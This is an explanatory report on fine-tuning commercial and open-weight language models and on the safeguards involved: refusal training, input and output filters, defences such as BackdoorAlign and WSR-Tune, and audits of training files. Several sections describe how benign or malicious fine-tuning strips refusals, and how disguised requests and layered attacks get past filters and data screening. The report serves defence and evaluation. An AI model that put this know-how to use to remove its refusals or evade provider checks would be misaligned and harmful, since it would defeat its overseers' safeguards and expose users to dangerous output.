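# Output filters and jailbreak defences for customised language models: flexibility against safety

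## What customers can change and which safeguards stand in the way

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, based on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon sell access to these models. Many customers want behaviour that the standard product lacks, such as a bank's house style, a hospital's vocabulary, or replies in a format that another program can read. A customised model is one whose behaviour a customer has changed through instructions, settings, further training or direct editing of the weights.

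Developers also train their models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and many run separate checks on the model's inputs and outputs. Customisation can change the same behaviour that refusal training shapes, so a customer who makes a model more compliant on one subject can make it more compliant on others, deliberately or without noticing. An output filter checks the model's answers separately, so it can stop a harmful one even when the model no longer refuses.

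### From instructions to weights

The mildest form of customisation is a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the customer writes once and the application places before every conversation. Mistral AI's guide *Fine-tuning API (legacy)* recommends using it to set the assistant's role and tone, the output format, and any policies the assistant should follow. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting it restores the default behaviour.

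Some hosting services also offer adjustable safety settings. The provider runs filters that sort text into categories such as violence or sexual content, and the customer chooses how strict each filter should be, within limits the provider sets. A publisher of crime fiction might loosen the violence filter, while a homework service for children might tighten all of them. Here too the model is unchanged, and the customer adjusts only the thresholds at which the filters intervene.

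Fine-tuning goes further by training a finished model on a smaller dataset, which changes its weights. Most customers who fine-tune a commercial model use a fine-tuning API, a service that lets them upload training data and use the resulting model without receiving its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the data consists of inputs paired with the answers the customer wants. Google Cloud describes the training as adjusting the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and those answers. The datasets can be small; Microsoft suggests 50 to 100 good examples for a first trial and 500 or more for a model in production.

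A case in Mistral AI's guide shows why a customer would fine-tune a model. The analytics company phospho needed its search assistant to identify which users' questions were news-related, so it fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small model, on answers from the much larger GPT-4-turbo. Accuracy rose from 87% to 96%, and recall, the share of relevant questions that the model picked out, rose from 20% to 90%. The tuned model also needed less explanation with each request, which cut the text it had to process, excluding the user's question, by 34%.

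Two variants of fine-tuning use preferences or scores instead of a single correct answer. In preference tuning, the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a grader. The model writes several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be code or another language model, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the documentation for Amazon's model-hosting service. The customer's intentions are largely expressed in the grader, so vetting only the questions will miss them.

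Open-weight models give customers the most freedom to make changes, because anyone may download and run the weights. Customers can do everything described above on private hardware and can also edit the weights directly, with no provider monitoring what they do.

### Where each safeguard sits

Safeguards differ in whether a customer can alter them. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, works by changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it can weaken refusals even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the original training data to keep that knowledge out of the weights, but they can only do this before training, and a customer who already has the material could in principle train it back in.

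Input filters check what the user sends, and output filters check what the model writes. Both are programs separate from the model's weights, so fine-tuning doesn't alter them and they keep working for as long as the provider runs them, though a filter may recognise harmful text less reliably once the model's style has changed. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers from the GPT-4 period, notes that providers can also monitor accounts and warn, restrict or ban a user who repeatedly triggers the filters. It also cites research in which telling the model to ignore harmful requests reduced harmful output. This safeguard is weaker than it looks for a tuned model, because it relies on the model following the instruction, and fine-tuning changes how well the model does that.

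To see the order in which these parts act, suppose a veterinary supplier has fine-tuned a model to answer questions from clinics, and a vet asks it for the dose of a sedative for a horse.

1. The application joins the question to the system prompt, which tells the model that it is assisting veterinary staff.
2. The input filter checks the text. A question about an animal's medication falls below its threshold, so the request goes through.
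3. The model composes a reply. The standard version might have advised the vet to consult a professional. The tuned one gives the dose.
4. The output filter checks the reply, either as the model writes it or once it is complete, and lets it pass.
5. The provider's logs record any flags against the account.

Suppose that a different user of the same product wants to sedate a person without that person's knowledge. If the user says so plainly, the input filter will probably stop the request. If the user disguises the purpose, the next protection is the model's own refusal, which may be weaker because the model has just been trained on several hundred answers to questions about sedatives. The output filter may then be the last check before the text reaches the user, and the harmful answer may be hard to detect because it could share most of its words with the answer given to a vet.

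Fewer safeguards apply when customers download a model's weights and run it themselves. Any refusals trained into the model remain, but no provider sees the traffic, and Clifford notes that anyone running such a model can often disable the filters and system prompt by changing a few lines of code.

### Legitimate need and misuse

Customers pay for customisation because the default model does not do what they need. Sometimes the developer has deliberately suppressed the behaviour they need. For example, a poison-information line has to discuss lethal doses, and a security firm has to discuss how intruders get in. The provider sees a dataset, a description of the business and perhaps a payment record, but not the customer's purpose.

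The contents of a fine-tuning dataset are a poor guide to whether it will make a model less safe. Microsoft names content moderation as a good use for a small fine-tuned model, and a company that trains one has to upload many abusive messages. Mistral AI describes safety tuning, in which the customer collects inputs that could provoke unsafe behaviour and pairs them with safe responses. A crude scan for harmful language would reject both datasets, although both exist to reduce harm. Yet a file of polite examples can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. A provider therefore risks turning away a legitimate customer, such as a poison helpline, if it blocks too much, and may help a poisoner if it blocks too little. Refusal training has a similar drawback, as Clifford points out, because a model trained to decline dangerous requests will also decline some harmless ones.

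It helps to separate three situations, because different safeguards bear on each.

A malicious customer who wants a model without protections controls the training data, the system prompt and the questions. No downstream user will complain about the result. The provider can inspect the training job before running it, keep filters in place that the customer cannot switch off, and close the account.

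A careless customer can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. For example, an insurer might tune a model on 800 courteous claims letters, check that the new letters read well, and put the model on its website without testing whether it still refuses what it used to refuse. This is benign fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning on harmless data with no intent to weaken safeguards. Inspecting the data achieves little here because the data is harmless. Training methods that preserve refusals would help, as would testing the finished model.

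End users can also attack the product of an honest, careful customer with jailbreaks, which are inputs or strategies that get a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. These attackers are weaker than a malicious customer because they control only their side of the conversation, and the customer can help the provider by supplying logs and blocking individual users. However, monitoring that counts violations per account will attribute the end users' behaviour to the customer, so a popular product with a few hundred hostile users could look worse than a small account run by one determined criminal.

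A single product can fit more than one of these descriptions. The insurer's weakened model, for example, is on a public website, so the first person to discover the weakness may well be someone looking for it.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Three rates recur in evaluations of these safeguards.

- Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. If testers send 200 such requests and 30 get a harmful answer, the rate is 15%.
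- False positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check wrongly flags. If a filter flags 50 out of 10,000 harmless messages, the rate is 0.5%.
- Flag rate is the share of all traffic that a filter flags, rightly or wrongly. If a filter flags 5,945 out of 1,000,000 messages, the rate is about 0.6%.

The last two are easy to confuse, and the difference depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Write *b* for the harmful share of traffic, *t* for the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

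flag rate = *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them and has a false positive rate of 0.5% will flag 950 harmful messages and 4,995 harmless ones. About 84% of the 5,945 flagged messages are therefore harmless, even though the filter wrongly flags only one harmless message in 200. This is normal when misuse is rare, so a provider can't treat every flag as proof of bad intent.

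Attack success rate depends on which requests the testers chose and what they counted as a harmful answer, and it usually describes a single attempt. A system with a low rate per attempt can still be fairly easy to beat if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

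### What customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI did more than any other large developer to make fine-tuning an ordinary product. It opened a trial service for GPT-3 in 2021, according to Arize's *The end of fine-tuning*, and extended fine-tuning to GPT-4o in August 2024. It is now closing its self-serve platform in stages. On 7 May 2026, according to OpenAI's published timeline, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one. On 2 July, so did organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

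Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. For many customers that will be soon, because GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini all shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. A model tuned from one of these on the last permitted day would have about a week of ordinary service. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a retired model.

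OpenAI attributes the shutdown of self-serve fine-tuning to falling demand. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company's email to developers, which says that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". This is an argument about cost and convenience, not evidence of a safety decision. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, conjectures in its commentary *The End of Finetuning* (2026) that a shortage of computing power would also explain the move.

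Other hosts still offer fine-tuning, mostly with conditions. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own platform, Foundry, on a different schedule. Under its June 2026 schedule, existing customers can keep training GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. For GPT-4.1, that is nine months after OpenAI's own cut-off. For everyone else, training on these models was due to end when the base models retired in October 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of the newer GPT-5 left preview in May, but customers need approval to use it.

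Amazon Bedrock offers supervised fine-tuning of Amazon's Nova models, several of Meta's Llama 3 models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, and Arize says that Anthropic has never offered self-serve fine-tuning itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models...* (2026) reports that Amazon extended reinforcement fine-tuning in February 2026 to open-weight models from OpenAI and from the Chinese Qwen family.

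Google lets customers tune more recent models than most providers do. According to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), its documentation covers Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Gemini 2.5 series. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a similar service for models such as Llama 3.1. Mistral AI has marked its fine-tuning API as deprecated and now promotes Forge, which its head of product told VentureBeat is a platform where companies and governments can customise models. The startup Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models across many processors.

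So a company that wants the strongest closed models will mostly customise them with instructions, while changes to the weights are mostly made to older, smaller or open-weight models. Latent Space reports that the coding-tool companies Cursor and Cognition, which are among the heaviest users, have increased their training of open models. An open-weight model tuned inside Bedrock still runs on Amazon's servers, where Amazon can filter its answers, but the same model on the customer's own machines has only the filters the customer chooses to install.

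## Fine-tuning without losing the model's refusals

Fine-tuning can remove nearly all of a model's refusals or almost none of them, depending on the data, the training method and the model. Researchers have proposed remedies for each stage of fine-tuning: adding safety examples to the customer's data, limiting how training may change the weights, and repairing the finished model. These remedies work fairly well when customers are careless, but the evidence that they stop malicious customers is much weaker.

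### How much is lost

The problem became widely known in 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free ChatGPT, through OpenAI's public API (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the model's attack success rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered from 5.5% to 31.8%. A similar collection called Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Refusals about malware, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others. More aggressive training settings generally weakened refusals further,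 so customers who fine-tune hastily take a greater risk.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether stronger refusal training would preserve a model's refusals through later fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra refusal training, on 256 examples in one version of each and about 10,000 in another. All four models then had an attack success rate of 0% on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. The researchers next trained every weight on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. Attack success on the Llama models rose to 85.7% for the version with 256 refusal examples and 59.6% for the version with 10,000. Llama without extra refusal training went from 6.2% to 75.4%, so the 256 examples gave no lasting protection. The Qwen models ended between 63% and 73%. Fine-tuning on Dolly instead of Alpaca gave similar results.

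These figures come from a rather destructive way to train. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the Llama version with 10,000 refusal examples fell from 63.1% to 47.2% after the 100 Alpaca examples. After 5,000 Alpaca examples it scored 27.6%, and guessing would give about 25%. A customer who tested such a Llama model would probably not ship it. Guo and colleagues call the loss of general ability mild, which fits Qwen better than Llama.

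LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a gentler and very common method, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. It delays the loss of refusals more than it prevents it. The same 100 examples raised attack success on the two Llama versions to 24.5% and 11.0%, and MMLU scores rose slightly on both. With 5,000 examples, attack success reached 58.8% and 31.2%.

Other researchers have found less damage, or none. *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) reports that tuning GPT-3.5 on PIQA, a set of everyday physical common-sense questions, did not raise attack success. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes the effect of harmless data as inconsistent across datasets and training settings, so its experiments used harmful data instead. Yet in *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA tuning raised average harmful rates from 1–5% to 19–31%, and common-sense data was among the worst. PIQA is also common-sense data, so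 a provider cannot predict the loss of refusals from a dataset's subject matter alone and has to measure it on the tuned model.

### Why refusals break before other skills

Fine-tuning on new material tends to erode what a model learned earlier, so some loss of refusals is unsurprising, but this doesn't explain why refusals decline so much more than other abilities. Guo and colleagues trained models on science questions and on recall of news articles, then fine-tuned them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Neither ability collapsed as refusals did. Llama's science accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% and its news score from 46.2 to 39.8, while Qwen lost about five points on science and two on news.

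One explanation is that refusal training mostly changes how the model responds to harmful requests and adds little to its ability to recognise them. The middle layers still detect that a request is harmful, while a small part of the last layers determines whether that signal leads to a refusal.

To test this, they measured how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. Write *Δ* for a small change to the weights of a model that refuses properly, and *D* for the resulting change in its answers to harmful requests. For small changes,

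*D* ≈ ½ *Δ*ᵀ*FΔ*.

Here *F* is the Fisher matrix. The researchers estimate it by averaging *gg*ᵀ over harmful requests, where *g* lists how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of the refusal. When an eigenvalue of *F* is large, a tiny change to the weights along its eigenvector alters refusals a lot.

Refusals depended on few directions in the model's weights. In the original model, the leading direction in each block of weights accounted for an average of 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in the last layer's output weights had grown 11.2-fold for refusals and about 1.2-fold for science questions.

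Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's internal state from the intact model into the tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last layer's state almost determines the next word by construction. Stronger evidence comes from forcing the tuned model to begin its answer with a stock apology. With no further training, this cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 refusal examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other version. An apology contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the tuned model must have kept that knowledge.

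A rival explanation, which is partly right, is that particular examples in the customer's data happen to train the model against refusing. When the researchers chose the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with refusals, attack success on the Llama models was 53–55%, compared with 63–83% for a random choice. A second way of ranking the examples helped less. Removing the worst examples from a customer's file could therefore reduce the damage, but much of it would remain.

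### Mixing safety examples into the customer's data

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's file before training. The model then learns from both sets at once by minimising

*L*(*θ*) = −Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*; *θ*),

where *θ* stands for the weights, *x* is a request, *y* is the answer the model should give, *p* is the probability the model assigns to that answer, and the sum runs over the customer's examples and the safety examples together. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) passes on a rule of thumb from earlier work: if about 5% of the examples are refusals, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

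The rule looks optimistic for a model that already refused harmful requests well. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the data, the rate was 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. Most of the damage remained, and adding more safety examples of the same kind beyond the first 250 did not help.

*BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a handful of training examples far more effective by adapting a trick from attackers, who sometimes train a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears. The provider instead trains the model to refuse properly whenever the provider's own hidden trigger appears.

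1. The provider generates a secret prefix *k*, made of 150 random tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).
2. It writes 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm, and puts *k* at the start of each one's system prompt. The customer's examples stay as they are.
3. It trains on everything together, minimising

 *L*(*θ*) = −Σ_C log *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*; *θ*) − Σ_S log *p*(*a* | *k* + *s*, *u*; *θ*),

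 where C is the customer's data, S is the safety data, *s* is a system prompt, *u* is a user's message, *a* is the answer, and *k* + *s* is the secret prefix followed by the system prompt.
4. Once the model is in service, the provider silently adds *k* to every request, harmful or not.

Wang and colleagues tested this on customer data consisting of 100 harmful examples. They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

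| Model and treatment | Attack success | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, before tuning | 5.5% | 82.5% | 67.9% |
| Tuned, no defence | 75.6% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Tuned, 11 ordinary safety examples | 60.0% | 70.9% | 66.5% |
| Tuned, 11 examples with the secret prefix | 14.9% | 69.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, before tuning | 3.3% | 51.2% | 45.8% |
| Tuned, no defence | 94.9% | 51.1% | 44.3% |
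| Tuned, 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 50.7% | 45.3% |
| Tuned, 11 examples with the secret prefix | 3.6% | 51.9% | 45.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo lost about 13 points on the science questions with or without the defence, so the harmful data probably caused the drop. The provider does nearly all of the extra work, preparing the examples and processing 150 more tokens with every request. The method also depends on the provider controlling what reaches the model, so it gives no protection once a customer holds the weights, and a leaked prefix would weaken it.

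Safety examples seem to work better when they look like the customer's own data. *Mimicking User Data* reports that matching the data's format and style restores refusals better than the alternatives it tested, with similar performance on the customer's task. This makes intuitive sense, because if every training example except the refusals is a quiz question, the model can learn to refuse only requests that don't look like quiz questions. Matching the format means preparing new safety examples for each fine-tuning job, although a provider could automate much of that.

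Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data can also make a model refuse more harmless requests from legitimate users. *DataRx* (2026) tested several proportions of safety examples on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that were being tuned for school mathematics. Lower attack success generally came with more refusals of harmless questions. With one safety dataset, a few examples greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again, perhaps because the examples covered too narrow a range of harms.

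*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how often safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. After training on only hard safety examples, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 32–36% of plain harmless requests and 74–84% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Adding an equal number of harmless examples, also worded like jailbreaks, reduced those refusals to 14–17% and 30–51% respectively, while attack success on a set of real jailbreaks rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. That would probably be a good trade for a poison-information line, whose ordinary questions sound alarming. The provider should therefore mix in harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and should count wrongly refused questions as well as harmful answers.

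### Limiting how training changes the weights

Instead of changing the data, a provider can restrict what training may do to the model. In general terms, it wants the change *ΔW* to the original weights *W*₀ that solves

minimise *L*_task(*W*₀ + *ΔW*) subject to *L*_safe(*W*₀ + *ΔW*) ≤ *L*_safe(*W*₀) + *ε*.

*L*_task is the model's error on the customer's data, *L*_safe is its error on a set of harmful requests paired with proper refusals, and *ε* is the increase in safety error that the provider will tolerate. Minimising *L*_task exactly within this limit would take a lot of compute, so practical methods approximate the solution, often by freezing the parts of the model that seem to matter for refusals.

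No single weight is responsible for refusals. Suppose, for simplicity, that refusals depend on the sum of two weights. Freezing one weight doesn't protect the sum, because training can still change the other. But if the provider represents the two weights by their sum and difference, it can freeze the sum and let training change the difference.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply this idea to whole layers with their WSR-Tune method. WSR-Tune works as follows for a layer with weight matrix *W*.

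1. Run the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and collect the inputs that reach the layer as the columns of a matrix *H*.
2. Factor *HH*ᵀ = *UΣU*ᵀ. The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions, and the diagonal matrix *Σ* gives the strength of the collected inputs along each one.
3. Rewrite the weights as *W̃* = *WU*. Since *W* = *W̃U*ᵀ, the layer computes exactly what it did before.
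4. Score every entry of *W̃* by *G* = Σ |∂*L*/∂*W̃*|, summed over the safety examples, where *L* is the model's error on one example. A high score means that changing the entry would affect refusals strongly.
5. Build a mask *M* that is 1 for the highest-scoring entries (10% of them in the standard setting) and 0 for the rest.
6. Train on the customer's data with a rule that leaves the masked entries alone. In its simplest form, each step is

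 *W̃* ← *W̃* − *η*(1 − *M*) ⊙ ∂*L*_task/∂*W̃*,

 where *η* is the step size and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

Kim and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured attack success as an average over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Ordinary full fine-tuning gave 20.8% attack success and 41.2% accuracy on the problems, compared with 6.9% and 39.0% for WSR-Tune.

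The contribution of the change of coordinates is less clear. Freezing the most important entries of the original matrix, without changing coordinates, was enough to reduce attack success to 9.2%, with 40.4% accuracy. The change of coordinates mattered much more on a separately prepared, safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. Freezing 10% of the original weights left attack success at 34.0%, while freezing 10% after the change of coordinates left it at 14.7%. Even freezing half of the original weights did not bring it that low.

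Before training, the provider needs a safety dataset and one extra matrix calculation per layer, which it can reuse. The customer lost about two points of accuracy in this test. Other constrained methods have different trade-offs. SaLoRA, for instance, adds a fixed safety module to LoRA that keeps the customer's changes away from directions important for refusals. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this hardly slows the model in use but doubles the storage needed for each customer's LoRA weights.

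### Repairing the model after training

If fine-tuning suppresses refusals rather than erasing them, a short repair should bring them back, and several experiments support this. In Guo and colleagues' tests, training on just 10 safety examples returned attack success to 0% after 100 harmless examples had broken the model's refusals. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Most general test scores held steady, but accuracy on yes/no reading questions dropped by 11 to 13 points in the fully tuned models that had started with 10,000 refusal examples. Multiple-choice tests also might not show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

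Another approach edits the weights directly. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes Safe LoRA, which takes trained LoRA weights and restricts the change they make to directions associated with safe behaviour. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares it with a newer repair method on models tuned on Dolly. Llama-3.1 8B still gave unsafe answers to 11.0% of harmful requests after Safe LoRA, and to 3.0% after the newer method. On Llama-2 7B, the rate was 0% with both methods and with SaLoRA. Many of these papers still use Llama-2, but a perfect score on it is weak evidence of how well a method would work on a more recent model.

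Repairs usually need the original, well-behaved model as a reference. Someone who has downloaded a specialised model may not have one, and the model may never have had good refusals. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by building a reference from the specialised model itself, as part of a four-step repair called SafeReAct. The researchers worked mainly with reasoning models that developers had made by training general models on long worked solutions. These models gave harmful answers to 23–45% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Refusals improved sharply when the researchers disabled the parts of the network most specific to reasoning, whereas disabling random parts made no difference. They concluded that the new skill had been masking the old refusals.

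1. Score each weight by |*W*|·‖*X*‖, its size times the strength of the inputs it receives, once on reasoning problems and once on safety data. Set to zero the weights that score high only on reasoning. The result is a reference model that reasons badly and refuses well.
2. Train the specialised model so that its internal state on harmful requests resembles the reference model's. The loss is

 *L*_align = Σ ‖*A*(*x*) − *R*(*x* + *r*)‖,

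 where *A* is the internal state of the model under repair, *R* is that of the reference model, *x* is a harmful request, *r* is a short reminder to avoid harmful content, and the sum runs over every fifth layer.
3. Keep its behaviour on ordinary work unchanged with a second loss,

 *L*_retain = Σ ‖*A*(*z*) − *O*(*z*)‖,

 where *z* is an example of the specialised task and *O* is the internal state of the model before the repair.
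4. Minimise the weighted sum

 *L* = *α*[(1 − *t*/2*T*) *L*_align + (*t*/2*T*) *L*_retain],

 where *t* is the current training step, *T* is the total number of steps and *α* sets the overall scale. Training therefore starts by working only on refusals and ends by giving both aims equal weight.

The training changes only a small set of LoRA weights and takes 300 steps on a single processor. Across four reasoning models, harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell to 0–1%, and accuracy on two mathematics tests dropped by at most two points. A medical model's harmful answers fell from 66% to 6%, while its score on medical exam questions fell from 77% to 74%. A finance model's harmful answers fell from 47% to 3%, but the researchers report no measure of its financial skill. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 2–3% to 3–4%. By comparison, a repair called SafeChain, which trains on over 50,000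 safety examples, cut one model's mathematics accuracy from 88% to 63%.

The near-zero figures probably overstate the method's benefit a little, because Li and colleagues also used both main tests to develop it. They used JailbreakBench to choose how many weights to disable and built the safety data for the first step from AdvBench. On XSTest, which they used for neither purpose, harmful answers fell from 8–27% to 2–5%, still a large improvement.

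A provider can also restore refusals while the model is in use, without altering the tuned weights. *HyperSafe* does this with an added network about 3–4% of the model's size, and reports harmful response rates below 1% on 12 test sets, with task accuracy within one point. The provider must then run extra computation on every request instead of once per fine-tuning job.

### Careless and malicious customers compared

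Nearly all of these results come from researchers testing their own methods, often on different models and with different definitions of a harmful answer. Two comparisons from 2026 test several defences under a single protocol.

Kim and colleagues tested nine methods on six models. The table shows a selection of the results, with attack success first and accuracy on the customer's task second. All the training data was harmless mathematics, so the experiments represent careless customers. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training data. Lisa alternates between safety data and task data while limiting how far the weights move. SN-Tune freezes the neurons that seem most important for safety, and SafeDelta reverses part of the weight change after training.

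| Method | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10.0% / 45.9% | 9.3% / 12.1% | 3.6% / 67.3% | 5.4% / 69.8% |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% / 46.6% | 6.2% / 14.0% | 6.7% / 67.7% | 8.5% / 70.9% |
| Lisa | 1.4% / 36.2% | 3.5% / 11.3% | 4.2% / 70.9% | 3.0% / 65.3% |
| SN-Tune | 29.0% / 48.2% | 54.4% / 13.6% | 37.6% / 69.5% | 36.9% / 74.4% |
| SafeDelta | 1.0% / 28.4% | 4.6% / 1.2% | 3.8% / 66.9% | 4.5% / 64.4% |
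| WSR-Tune | 1.4% / 49.6% | 5.6% / 13.7% | 2.7% / 70.8% | 5.0% / 70.8% |

Only WSR-Tune lowered attack success on all six models, though its developers ran the comparison and chose the settings for the other methods. SN-Tune made every model less safe than using no defence. SafeDelta protected Llama-3.1-8B by destroying nearly all of its ability at the task, and plain mixing made Qwen and Gemma slightly less safe. Ordinary fine-tuning had done little harm to those two models, so any defence had little to fix. A provider that applies a published method without testing it on its own model could end up worse off than with no defence.

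The second comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes malicious customers. It tested defences that a developer builds into a model before any customer gets access to it. The developer does this hardening once, whereas methods like Lisa add work to every fine-tuning job. For each model and type of training, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly it met a harmful request.

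The CRL defence lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but after malicious training the model scored 0.85 with or without it. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's result on a general knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any customer had tuned it. Careful adjustment of the defences helped against weak attacks. Booster, which simulates harmful training in advance, cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker had little harmful data and few training steps. Against a full-strength attack, no version of Booster or TAR brought the score below 0.82.

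Hossain and colleagues assume an attacker who holds the weights. A customer of a fine-tuning API has fewer options, because the provider chooses the training method, can add safety examples and can repair the result. That is why the BackdoorAlign figures look so much better. But those figures come from fine-tuning on openly harmful data, and a customer who expects a defence can prepare for it. The survey of fine-tuning security describes an attack on GPT-4 through OpenAI's API that got past a combination of data screening, safety examples added to the training data, tests of the tuned model and output classifiers. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) warned that no available mitigation could guarantee prevention, and the 2026 comparisons do not overturn that.

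Most of the defences have been tested only on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, though SafeReAct worked on two 32-billion-parameter models. Hossain and colleagues found that an undefended Llama-3-70B-Instruct was at least as easy to corrupt as the 8-billion-parameter version. It is unknown whether the defences would work on the much larger models that companies sell.

For a careless customer, such as the insurer with its 800 claims letters, a provider could reasonably use LoRA, add a few safety examples written like claims letters, and run a short repair if tests show that the model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. This would probably lower accuracy by a point or two and cause a few more unnecessary refusals. The same measures hinder a malicious customer, but a provider that relied on them alone would be depending on refusals that the customer is trying to remove.

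## Checking the training data and the tuned model before release

A provider that runs a fine-tuning API holds both the customer's training file and the finished model, so it can look for signs of a harmful job before anyone uses the model. It can moderate the training examples one by one, review the file as a whole, run safety tests on the tuned model, and compare that model with the original. These checks stop crude misuse with little effort, but subtler jobs get past most of them. An AI agent that combines all four does better, though it still misses many harmful jobs. Because honest customers vastly outnumber malicious ones, most of the jobs such an agent flags would probably be innocent.

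### From single examples to the finished model

The provider moderates individual examples first, because it can do this before using any computing power on training. A classifier scores each example for categories such as violence or hate, and the provider rejects the file if too many examples exceed a threshold. This stops a customer who uploads a file of plainly harmful answers. But Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that harmless-looking examples can combine to make a fine-tuning job harmful, so checks on individual examples can miss it.

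Moderation also flags a good deal of innocent material. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's public moderation tool over the training files of eight adversarial jobs, meaning jobs designed to produce a model that helps with harmful requests. The tool flagged nothing in most of these files, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a public dataset that the researchers treat as benign. One flagged passage was only a reflection on what death is. A provider that rejected every file with more than 5% of its examples flagged would have rejected HelpSteer and accepted most of the adversarial files.

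Reviewing the dataset as a whole can reveal patterns that no single example shows, such as an odd instruction repeated throughout the file. Reading a sample is often not enough. If 10 of 1,000 examples are adversarial, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has about an 82% chance of missing them all. Egler and colleagues therefore had a small, cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, go through each file in blocks of 100 examples and copy out anything suspicious, then condensed the results into one summary. This helped expose a fine-tuning job whose training file was 99% harmless.

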